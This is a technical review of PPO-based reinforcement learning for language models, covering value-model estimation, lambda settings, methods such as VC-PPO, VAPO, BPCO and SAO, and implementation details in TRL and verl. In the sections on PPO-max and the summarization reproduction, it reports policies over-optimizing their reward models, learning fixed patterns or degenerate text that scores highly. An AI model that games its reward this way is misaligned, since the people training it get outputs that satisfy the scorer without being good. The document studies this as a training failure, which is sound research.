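Early in training, few of the value model's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, and the share rose to only about 65%. For most of training, the model did little better than chance at giving its highest prediction to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied.

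The usual measure of a value model's quality gave no warning of this. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

The value model's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates that it is well trained. But suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A value model that recognizes only whether a problem is easy or hard, and predicts the matching success rate at every token, has an explained variance of 0.81. It provides a good baseline but no information about individual steps.

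*Hista and Numca* (2026) reports a similar weakness. On problems the value model had not yet trained on, its predictions were no better than the average reward of a group of responses, which is GRPO's baseline. Its predictions were only slightly better after it had trained on those problems.

VinePPO replaces the value model with sampling. At each reasoning step, the policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value. If six of nine continuations succeed from the start of a step and three of nine succeed from its end, every token in that step gets an advantage of $-0.33$. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one.

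The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so the experiment is good evidence that better credit assignment helps. However, the solutions were short by today's standards, and sampling nine continuations at every step of a 20,000-token solution would take far more compute.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

When responses were longer, poor value estimates made PPO training fail. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at ByteDance with standard PPO. Its responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems fell too.

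Yuan and colleagues traced the problem partly to the value model's starting weights, which came from a reward model, as in the early RLHF studies. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give unfinished text a low score. When used as a value model, it predicts too low a value at first and raises its prediction as the response grows. Each rise adds a positive residual to the advantage estimate, and early tokens have more of these residuals ahead of them than late ones. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the bias adds about 0.02 to the advantage of an early token but only 0.008 to that of a token with ten residuals left. They argue that this favours early tokens over late ones and so teaches the policy to stop sooner.

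VC-PPO addresses this with two changes. The first is value pretraining, which keeps the policy fixed while the value model learns to predict the final rewards of the policy's responses. The second is to set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value model's targets and to a lower number for the policy's advantages. The table shows AIME scores with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
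| GRPO | 35.8 |
| PPO with value pretraining only | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. Scores also varied with the length of value pretraining. After 100 steps of PPO, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the value model overfitted during the longest pretraining.

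Some 2026 systems still use a form of value pretraining. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, runs one epoch of training before the main run and keeps only the value model from it. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a 15-step warm start for an agent that operates iPhone apps. Without it, errors in the untrained value model dominate the advantages and cause large, disruptive early updates. That system also sets the value model's learning rate to 100 times the policy's.

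### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long responses differently. At 0.95, the final score influences roughly the last 20 tokens, which may be half of a short answer but a tiny part of a long solution. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore set the policy's $\lambda$ separately for each response of length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

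With $\alpha$ set to 0.05, the score mainly influences the last 5% of any response. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token response, 0.998 for a 10,000-token one, and below 0.95 for responses shorter than 400 tokens.

VAPO combines this formula with VC-PPO's two changes and four others. With VAPO, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 with plain PPO and 50 with DAPO, which has no value model. Three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61, and none crashed. The researchers then removed one component at a time.

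| Removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for policy and value model | 33 |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Clip-higher | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Sixteen responses per prompt instead of one | 55 |

The three changes to value training and advantage estimation had some of the largest effects. But the losses from removing each component in turn add up to 123 points, more than twice the total improvement of 55, so the components depend on each other. The 49-point loss without value pretraining shows that this recipe needs it, but doesn't measure how much value pretraining would add on its own.

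Early tokens still depend on the value model under VAPO's $\lambda$, because the final residual's weight at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for a response of any length. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that weight is $2 \times 10^{-9}$. VAPO works because its value model is better, not because the score reaches early tokens directly.

### Plain PPO with λ = 1

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, avoided the collapse more simply by using ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$ for both models and no KL penalty. Their model, trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, scored 48.1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had scored 47.0 from that base with GRPO and about ten times as many training steps. In a direct comparison, $\lambda = 0.95$ made the reward rise slowly and fluctuate, and made response lengths unstable.

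Open-Reasoner-Zero's recipe also differs from ByteDance's failed PPO runs in other ways. Its value model started from the base model with a random output layer, which avoids the bias introduced by starting from a reward model. Each batch contained 64 responses to each of 128 prompts and was used for 12 updates to the value model but only one to the policy. With a single policy update, clipping never takes effect, so the method is close to REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Its success therefore provides little evidence about PPO's clipped objective.

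The ByteDance results seem to contradict those of Open-Reasoner-Zero. In VC-PPO, raising the policy's $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1 lowered the AIME score from 41.9 to 29.4. Batch size may explain the difference, because a lower $\lambda$ reduces gradient noise and so helps less when a large batch has already reduced it. Open-Reasoner-Zero averages the gradient over 8,192 responses in each policy update, while the plain PPO run in the VAPO experiments averaged it over 512, which makes that run's gradient about four times as noisy.

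Ahmadian and colleagues had also found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best in short RLHF runs. Researchers now largely agree on $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets, but the best setting for the policy seems to depend on the batch and the quality of the value model.

### Adding one repair at a time

VAPO changed many things at once. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, August 2026) built a recipe called BPCO step by step, using the test with 1,460 solvable problems. Each iteration had 1,024 responses and four policy updates. The paper also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to check for overfitting to the small training set. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

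| Change | Policy's $\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 1 | Reward rises, then collapses |
| DPPO's clipping rule | 1 | Stable |
| Lower $\lambda$ | 0.99 | Unstable again |
| Predictions limited to the reward range | 0.99 | Stable, with reward approaching 1 |
| Final reward as the value target | 0.99 | Steadier and faster |
| No normalization of advantages | 0.99 | Similar reward, better AIME accuracy |
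| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$ | Varies | Slower fit, less overfitting |

The new clipping rule stopped PPO from collapsing before Qi and colleagues had changed the value model, so the collapse is evidence against ratio clipping rather than value models. They then chose $\lambda = 0.99$ because it lets more of the value model's errors into the policy update, which let them see which repairs control those errors.

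A standard value model can predict any number, even when rewards are always 0 or 1. If it predicts 1.3 and the answer turns out to be right, the advantage is $1 - 1.3 = -0.3$ at $\lambda = 1$, and training makes a correct response less likely. BPCO passes the raw output $z$ through a function that always stays within the reward range:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

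For rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5 and an output of 10 gives 0.97.

The next change is the separate $\lambda$ from VC-PPO, which makes the final reward the value model's target. This is called a Monte Carlo target because it comes from a complete sampled outcome. With the old targets, explained variance rose almost to 1 while training remained unstable. The value model could easily match those targets without predicting the reward well, because they contained its own earlier predictions.

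Normalizing advantages causes problems when the policy is already good. Suppose the policy solves 99% of problems and the value model always predicts 0.99. Successes have an advantage of 0.01 and failures have an advantage of $-0.99$, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage about ten times larger, even though updates should be shrinking at this point.

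Qi and colleagues also gave the value model the reference answer, which the policy never sees. This is legitimate because the value model is used only in training. In the small test, the reward rose faster, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, where overfitting was less of a risk, the reference answer improved both reward and AIME accuracy.

In the larger experiments, the competing value-model method already used Monte Carlo targets, a length-adaptive $\lambda$ and DPPO's clipping rule. BPCO added only unnormalized advantages and a limit on the value model's predictions, and it did better on math with models of 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. With one 30-billion-parameter model, the competing method's AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps. Removing the limit on predictions clearly hurt performance in the 1.5-billion-parameter runs,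 while normalizing the advantages again made only a modest difference.

With the same total number of responses, BPCO also beat a GRPO variant that used 16 responses per prompt in two of the three math set-ups and matched it in the third. The paper acknowledges that this comparison leaves out the value model's extra computation and memory. BPCO needs a known reward range. Verifiable rewards have one, but a typical RLHF reward model can produce any score, so BPCO's results may not carry over to RLHF without another way to set that range.

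### Keeping up with the policy

A value model can also fail by falling behind the policy it is supposed to evaluate. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., July 2026) addresses this with SAO, a method for asynchronous training on long tasks. SAO uses one response per prompt and updates the value model twice for every policy update.

SAO also freezes the value model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from these layers. For agents, SAO leaves tool output out of the advantage calculation because the policy did not choose it, and links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next.

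The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One value update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| All value-model layers trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| GRPO with SAO's limits on probability ratios | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |

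Both changes to the value model seem to help, but not consistently. Freezing the attention layers added 6.7 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 2.3-point gain from the extra value update amounts to less than one problem. The last row shows that a simple running average cannot replace the value model when there is one response per prompt. GRPO comes much closer to replacing it because it compares several responses from nearly the same policy.

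Hou and colleagues also tested VAPO in this asynchronous setting, where it collapsed after about 90 steps. VAPO lacked SAO's stricter limits on probability ratios, so its value model may not have caused the collapse.

SAO sets $\alpha$ to 1.5 in the length-adaptive formula, which gives the final residual a weight of about 51% at the first token, compared with 8% in BPCO and almost zero in VAPO. The newer methods therefore rely less on the value model's intermediate predictions, although they train that model more carefully.

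Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. It had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the new model's tasks ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which were hard to average within a group, so the team switched to PPO with a value model. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques behind both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

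The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out. Its success shows that PPO-style training with a value model is practical at this scale, though it can't be credited to the value model alone, since much else changed between versions.

### Classification instead of regression

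*Start Classifying* (2026) trains the value model by classification instead of regression on squared error. The value model divides the range of possible rewards into 101 bins and gives each a probability. PPO then uses the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities, as the prediction. With five bins at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the prediction is 0.65.

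The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward, so neighbouring bins also get some probability. This technique, HL-Gauss, comes from earlier work on regression. The rest of PPO stays the same, and the baseline already includes value pretraining and several of VAPO's other improvements.

The experiments compared several targets on a 7-billion-parameter math model. The table shows averages over five competition datasets, with 256 samples per problem.

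| Training method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO (no value model) | 16.0% | 42.3% |
| PPO with regression | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two bins, right or wrong | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| All probability in one of 101 bins | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Probability split between the two nearest bins | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

HL-Gauss was best on both measures. It also raised average accuracy from 15.3% to 17.2% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 44.9% to 47.1% on questions that required a search engine. The two-bin version always predicts within the reward range, as BPCO does, but its average accuracy was no better than regression's. Limiting the range may matter less here because these runs used $\lambda = 1$.

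The differences between the classification methods are harder to interpret. With $\lambda = 1$, every target is exactly 0 or 1, so putting all the probability in one bin is almost the same as splitting it between two neighbours. A gap of 2.7 points between such similar methods suggests that chance accounts for part of the variation.

*Start Classifying* attributes the improvement to better-calibrated predictions. With regression, the average advantage on AIME 2024 was $-0.60$ for failed responses and $+0.23$ for successful ones, so failures had 2.6 times the influence of successes. With HL-Gauss, the two averages were about equal in size. However, accurate predictions can also produce an imbalance. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time and the value model correctly predicts 0.8, failures get an advantage of $-0.8$ and successes $+0.2$.

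Comparing the value model's predictions directly with true values gives more convincing evidence. The study estimated the true values from 256 continuations, as VinePPO did, and found that HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 19%. The improvement was largest in states where the policy was likely to fail, with a Brier score of 0.296 for regression and 0.121 for HL-Gauss. Overestimating the chance of success in these states makes the penalty for failure too large.

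### Is the value model worth its cost?

Memory is the most obvious reason to drop the value model. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that a 7-billion-parameter value model needs 112 GB for its weights and optimizer data, or 16 bytes per parameter. It also needs its own learning rate, starting weights and update schedule, and a poor choice can make training collapse, as happened at ByteDance. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses, which needs no training and can't become outdated as the policy changes.

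A value model can give each token its own credit, which is the usual argument for keeping it, but many successful recipes get less of this benefit than the argument suggests. With $\lambda = 1$, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero and *Start Classifying*, the value model only reduces noise, and it can't penalize a bad step in a successful response. SAO's experiments give some support to finer credit. After 400 steps, token-level values gave 89.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 85.8% and 87.3% for two methods that assigned one value to each turn of an agent's work.

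Assigning credit more finely can also do harm when the reward is unreliable. Chen and colleagues argue that human preferences apply to whole responses or sentences, so dividing a noisy preference score among individual tokens can amplify its errors. This concern applies more to RLHF than to math problems with checkable answers.

A stronger argument for PPO is that it can learn from a single response per prompt. With a budget of 1,024 responses, groups of 16 cover only 64 prompts, while PPO can cover 1,024. More prompts don't guarantee better results, since VAPO scored 5 points higher with 16 responses per prompt than with one. But collecting a group of responses is often impractical for an agent. Its attempts may take hours and finish at very different times, and a real user may give feedback on only one.

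Results from other areas of reinforcement learning also favour value models on long tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other methods without a value model on five classic control problems, using ten seeds each. PPO did clearly better on all of them except CartPole, a short balancing task. The comparison is only a rough guide to text, because its GRPO groups combined unrelated episodes, whereas GRPO normally compares responses to the same prompt.

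Current evidence favours a value model most clearly for long agent tasks, where groups of responses are hard to form. For short responses that take little compute to sample, using the group's average reward is simpler and often works about as well.

A learned baseline may not require a second full-size model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) introduces POISE, which trains a small predictor on the policy's internal states and uses two responses per prompt. POISE beat PPO on the overall average for two models, but the results varied by subject. On logic problems, POISE scored 22.3 to PPO's 13.5 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but 17.1 to PPO's 18.7 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

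## Which implementation choices decide whether a PPO run succeeds?

PPO's clipped objective leaves many implementation decisions open. Developers must choose how to scale the rewards, how to initialize the value model's weights, how many responses to include in a batch, and how to handle a response that never ends. Because of these choices, two correct implementations of PPO can behave very differently.

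### Code details in robot control

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, studied why PPO did better than its predecessor, TRPO, on simulated robots. They found nine techniques in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. These included dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, clipping the value loss, lowering the learning rate over time and limiting the size of the gradient. Most of these techniques also apply to TRPO, so the researchers tested both algorithms with and without them. Each table entry is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents.

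| Algorithm | Extra techniques | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | Best combination found | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the extra techniques, PPO was slightly worse than TRPO on Walker2d and slightly better on Hopper and Humanoid. The techniques account for all of PPO's lead over plain TRPO on Walker2d, 79% of it on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. When both algorithms used the techniques, TRPO beat PPO on Humanoid.

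Clipping mattered less than its place in the algorithm suggests. Removing it made little difference on Humanoid but lowered the score by 425 points on Walker2d. Even with clipping, the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded the limit. The first update on each batch is always unclipped, so its size depends on the gradient and the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues suspect this is why PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate.

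"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested only four of the nine techniques separately, because compute was limited. Reward scaling, a decreasing learning rate and orthogonal initialization of the weights each had a large effect. Orthogonal initialization has no direct counterpart in language model alignment, where training starts from pretrained weights.

### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

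Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study for RLHF in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with plain PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The reward rose and the training loss settled, as in a successful run, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The policy had learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly. The researchers call this pattern collapse, but it is a case of reward over-optimization, because the optimizer was increasing the reward as intended.

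Three other measurements did reveal the problem. The KL divergence from the supervised model rose, responses became longer, and their perplexity fell, which means the policy had become more certain of its own text. The distribution of rewards on held-out prompts kept its shape while training was stable, then developed a long tail of very high scores. An average can hide such a tail. If every response scores 1 and then 5% of them jump to 9, the average rises only to 1.4, which looks like ordinary progress.

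A developer can't use these signals to tell which of two similar models is better. Length and perplexity changed early even in stable runs, so a developer has to watch for changes that continue or accelerate.

The researchers then varied one part of PPO at a time.

| Choice | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear benefit |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | More stable, at least for a time |
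| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty at every token | Stable over long runs |
| Bonus for high entropy | Works only with careful tuning |
| Different limits on the probability ratio | Little difference |
| Different limits on the gradient | Little difference |
| Training the value model before PPO | Steadier |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

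The entropy bonus was especially fragile, since changing its threshold by 10% made training fail. Clipping and normalizing the rewards seemed to delay the drift rather than stop it, probably because normalization compares each score with a running average. As the policy's scores rise, the average rises too, so the policy needs still higher scores to get the same reward.

PPO-max combines the choices that worked best. It normalizes and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty. The value model starts from the reward model's weights and trains alone before PPO begins. PPO-max also clips the value loss, limits the size of the gradient, keeps a small rollout buffer and mixes in some ordinary language-model training, as InstructGPT did. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps.

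The KL penalty was the most important of these choices. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical. The quality of the reward model may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues' reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 30,000 Chinese comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that over-optimization starts earlier when reward models are small or trained on little data.

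Accuracy alone did not show whether a reward model was good enough. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

Human raters preferred PPO-max to the supervised model on 62% of harmful English prompts and preferred the supervised model on 5%. On ordinary English requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. This shows that the whole recipe improves on supervised training, but the raters did not compare PPO-max with plain PPO. The tests of individual choices compare training curves on a subset of the data, so they are better evidence about stability than about final quality.

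### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization results

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiment with open models and documented 25 details that the reproduction depended on or revealed. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds each. They used the same learning rate for supervised training, reward modelling and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately.

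| Reward model | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human comparisons | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The policies also improved with size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPO's summaries were longer than those of the supervised models, but PPO also won comparisons between summaries of similar length.

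Two of the four smallest policies failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One wrote long strings of words without spaces. Yet these two runs received a higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. All four used the same code and settings, so careful implementation did not prevent failure with a weak reward model.

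### How a response ends

Software processes responses in batches of equal length, so it fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Many programs use the end marker as padding, which causes a problem that is easy to miss. Supervised training ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end marker, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

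The reward model also depends on the end marker, because it learns to score a response only at that position. Its outputs at other positions have no defined meaning and are almost always negative. For one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 just before the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. A program that reads the score one position too early would train the policy on a meaningless number.

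A response that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score, so the researchers gave it a fixed score of −1, which they believe OpenAI also did. This discourages endless text only if ordinary responses score above −1. One supervised summary in the study scored −3.4, which is lower than the score for a response that never ended.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. In PPO, it makes the same weights give different probabilities on each pass. Suppose the software stores a token's probability as 0.30, then recomputes it as 0.24 with different parts switched off. The ratio is 0.8, as if training had made the token 20% less likely, although the weights haven't changed. The same noise affects the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off in all three stages.

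### The value model's starting weights

Huang and colleagues initialized the value model from the reward model. Zheng and colleagues compared this with initializing it from the supervised model and found similar results. In long reasoning tasks, however, Yuan and colleagues attributed part of PPO's collapse to initializing the value model from the reward model.

Response length probably explains the disagreement. The negative outputs in the example above show the bias that Yuan and colleagues described. But in a summary of at most 53 tokens, the final score still reaches the early tokens, and the value model has few tokens to score incorrectly. Training the value model alone before PPO helped with both short and long responses.

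### The scale of the rewards

The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, but it determines how much the KL penalty matters. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the coefficient $\beta$. In the summarization study, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 for the largest one. With $\beta = 0.05$ for both, the penalty relative to the spread of scores was about 29% weaker for the larger model.

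Dividing all rewards, including the KL penalties, by a constant leaves the size of the policy's steps about the same, because the usual optimizer, Adam, adjusts for the overall size of the gradient. This may be why reward scaling did not help Zheng and colleagues. It helped in robot control, perhaps because total rewards there grow greatly as a robot learns to stay upright, and a value network that starts untrained has to predict those growing totals.

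Huang and colleagues also tested a form of normalization called reward whitening. It rescales each token's reward $R_t$ using the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the batch, then adds the mean back:

$$R_t' = \frac{R_t - m}{s} + m$$

Whitening rewards made summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often, though they did about as well as summaries of the same length trained without whitening. The formula suggests why they were shorter. Suppose every response has 20 tokens, the last token gets a reward of 2 and the others get 0. Then $m = 0.1$ and $s \approx 0.44$, so each zero becomes about −0.13. Every extra token now lowers the total reward, so the policy can increase it by stopping sooner. If the scores were negative, the effect would be reversed.

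### Should PPO normalize advantages?

Studies disagree about whether normalizing the advantages is a good idea, but they tested it in different settings.

| Study | Reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Learned from human preferences | Normalize |
| Zheng and colleagues | Learned from human preferences | Control the rewards instead |
| BPCO | Right or wrong answers | Don't normalize |

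With a learned reward, normalization keeps updates a similar size whatever the scale of the scores. Rewards of 0 and 1 already have a fixed scale, and BPCO did better on AIME without normalization.

The two RLHF studies differ in other ways. Zheng and colleagues combined normalization with clipping, so their result does not isolate normalization. They also normalized within minibatches of 32 responses, where the mean and standard deviation are noisy, while Huang and colleagues did not split their batches of 512. Zheng and colleagues found that changes to the advantages and to the value loss could interfere with each other, so they advised against combining several kinds of rescaling.

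### Two failures that produce no error message

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter.

In some versions of the software, PPO loaded the adapter from supervised training with its weights frozen. The program still generated responses and calculated a loss, but no weights changed. The fix was to merge the supervised adapter into the model and add a new one that initially has no effect, so that the policy starts from the supervised model and can learn.

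This failure is hard to spot because some of the usual measurements look normal. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the TRL library's PPO documentation, advises that the average probability ratio should stay around 1, but the ratio is also exactly 1 when the weights are frozen and there is no numerical noise. A better check is whether the ratio's variance and the KL divergence from the supervised model are still zero after several updates. Developers can also compare the adapter's weights before and after an update.

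The second failure involves numerical precision. Haque and colleagues report that with BF16, the common 16-bit number format, probability ratios exceeded one million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. They attribute this to rounding. Software calculates the ratio by subtracting two log-probabilities and taking the exponential:

$$r_t = e^{\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

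BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Rounding two log-probabilities near −10 can therefore change their difference by up to 0.0625 and the ratio by about 6%, which is almost a third of the increase that PPO's upper limit of 1.2 allows. A ratio of one million requires a difference of 13.8, so the extreme ratios must have come from larger errors earlier in the calculation or from another fault.

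The study's experiment does not settle the matter. One version with an unfrozen adapter failed on its first minibatch, but it also had no reference model. The version that worked used 32-bit numbers, a reference model, and normalized and clipped rewards. It also skipped minibatches with an average ratio above 5 and kept a backup to restore the last valid weights. The paper also defines its ratio relative to the supervised model, whereas PPO's ratio compares the policy with its previous version. Computing log-probabilities and ratios in 32 bits is still a sensible precaution. In large asynchronous systems, the sampling software adds a separate precision problem.

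With these protections, all 15 runs finished, but only three improved the reward significantly, and one made it significantly worse. The five largest gains came from supervised models with a perplexity below 20. Three other models below that threshold did not improve, so a fluent starting model was not enough. The reward models had learned to recognize artificially damaged text rather than human preferences. The significance tests also did not account for variation between training runs.

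### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

Together, these three settings control how far the policy moves and how noisy its updates are. Zheng and colleagues used a policy learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with 32 responses per update, while Huang and colleagues used a rate six times as high with 512. An average over 32 responses is about four times as noisy as one over 512, so the smaller batch calls for smaller steps. A developer who copies a learning rate without the batch size may therefore get a very different result.

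The libraries TRL and verl both make four updates per batch by default. TRL goes through the whole batch four times, while verl splits it into four minibatches and uses each once. Clipping can therefore take effect even in verl, which trains on each response only once.

### Defaults in current libraries

Hugging Face based TRL's PPO program on the summarization reproduction. verl's guide to its training settings, *训练配置参数与指标说明* (updated in July 2026), lists defaults closer to recent practice with verifiable rewards.

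| Setting | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Value model learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 | 4 |
| GAE's $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | No penalty |
| Limit on changes to value predictions | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1 |
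| Maximum response length | 53 tokens | 512 tokens |

Both libraries set $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$, PPO's best-known settings, but they differ in most of the others. TRL's defaults work on summarization, the task they came from. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini preferred PPO's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model's. But raising the response length to several thousand tokens while leaving $\lambda$ at 0.95 recreates the conditions in which PPO collapsed at ByteDance.

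verl's defaults carry a different risk. They omit the KL penalty, which is common with automatically checked answers but dangerous with a weak reward model. They also omit value pretraining, which VAPO depended on for long reasoning. TRL leaves the penalty for a missing end marker switched off, but its documentation recommends using one. That penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the response's score, so unlike a fixed score of −1, it can never raise a low score.

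verl can also replace PPO's clipping rule with DPPO, GSPO, CISPO or Clip-Cov by changing one setting. This makes it easier to compare loss functions while keeping the rest of the program the same, although a learning rate that suits one loss may not suit another.

Defaults can change between versions. An older configuration of verl set the entropy bonus coefficient to 0.001, while the current default is 0. A paper that describes its baseline only as "PPO with default settings" therefore doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce it, even if it names the library.

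## Why are new methods compared with PPO, and is it still the default?

Researchers give four reasons for using PPO as a baseline. It was the first algorithm to train language models on human preferences at scale, free software soon made it easy to run, it works with almost any kind of reward, and many later methods are PPO with some part removed. Only the last reason makes the comparison informative in itself, because the comparison can show the effect of removing that part. By 2026, many papers on reasoning and agents used GRPO as the baseline instead.

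### An early lead

Lambert writes that when ChatGPT appeared, it was widely known that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO, and many early projects built on that. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, also says PPO became the default because the first major RLHF studies used it. But those studies mainly compared PPO with supervised models and human writers. They showed that reinforcement learning helped, but did not show that PPO was better than simpler kinds.

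Despite its early lead, PPO never gave language model researchers a common score to beat, because each laboratory used its own base model, reward model and data. Researchers who want a PPO baseline usually have to train it themselves, so its strength depends on how carefully they tune it.

Open software made it easier to compare new methods with PPO. RL4LMs offered PPO in 2022, and TRL and verl still include it. But PPO is no longer the only choice in such libraries. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, names verl and ReaL as sources of production-quality GRPO code.

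### How general is PPO?

PPO needs only a numerical score, which can come from a reward model, a software test or a game. OpenAI used PPO to train OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at an expert level. PPO can also use a separate reward for each step of a response.

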